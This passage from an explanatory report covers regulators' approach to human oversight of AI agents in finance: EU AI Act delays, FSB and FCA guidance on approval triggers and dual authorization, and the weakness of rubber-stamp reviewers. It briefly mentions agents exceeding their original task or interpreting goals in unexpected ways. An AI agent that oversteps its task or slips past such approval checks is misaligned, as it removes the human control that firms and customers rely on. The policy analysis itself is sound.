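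These duties do not apply yet. The main date for high-risk systems was originally August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit and biometrics, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products, and explains that the EU wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

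### What financial regulators expect

Financial authorities have been more specific about agents that move money. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its guidance isn't binding. In June 2026 it published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The suggested controls include requiring human approval or dual authorization for agents' transactions above a certain value, and keeping agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person has to carry out the payment. The FSB also suggests requiring approval when an agent takes a high-risk step or goes beyond its original task.

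The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version in October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped the draft's recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. That change could matter for separation of duties, because if agents counted as employees, a bank might try to satisfy a two-person rule with two copies of the same model.

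The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which can enforce its rules, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The business and its senior managers are therefore responsible for a payment an agent makes, but this principle does not establish whether a person must approve the payment first.

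### Mandatory review and its limits

Some officials doubt that a person should be required at each step. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. This view is reasonable because managers who must answer for a loss have a reason to choose whichever check works best, whether that is a person, a test or a spending cap. A law requiring human review could force a firm to keep a reviewer who overturns more right answers than wrong ones.

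Holding managers accountable works only if the consequences for them are roughly proportionate to the harm, and firms often don't bear all the losses they cause. Suppose a stadium uses face recognition to exclude banned fans. Having a second person carefully check each face match costs $2 and prevents one wrongful ejection per 100 matches, or $200 per ejection prevented. A wrongful ejection costs the stadium a $50 refund and the fan $500 in travel and other expenses. The stadium would save money by skipping the second check, and few fans would sue over $500. A law requiring two people to check each face match could therefore prevent wrongful ejections that the threat of lawsuits would not.

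The same stadium also has a reason to comply as cheaply as possible. At $20 an hour, a careful six-minute check costs $2. A second person who clicks "confirm" after two seconds costs about one cent and leaves the same record. Every match would then have the second signature the law requires, but that signature would provide almost no protection.

The FSB's draft tries to address this by defining effective oversight. People need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and firms should reward them for the quality of their decisions. Training and a clear job description can provide the ability and authority, but the incentive is harder to provide when the reviewer's employer pays for every delay and mistakes harm someone else.

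The draft also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve what agents recommend. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, so regulators could instead require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.
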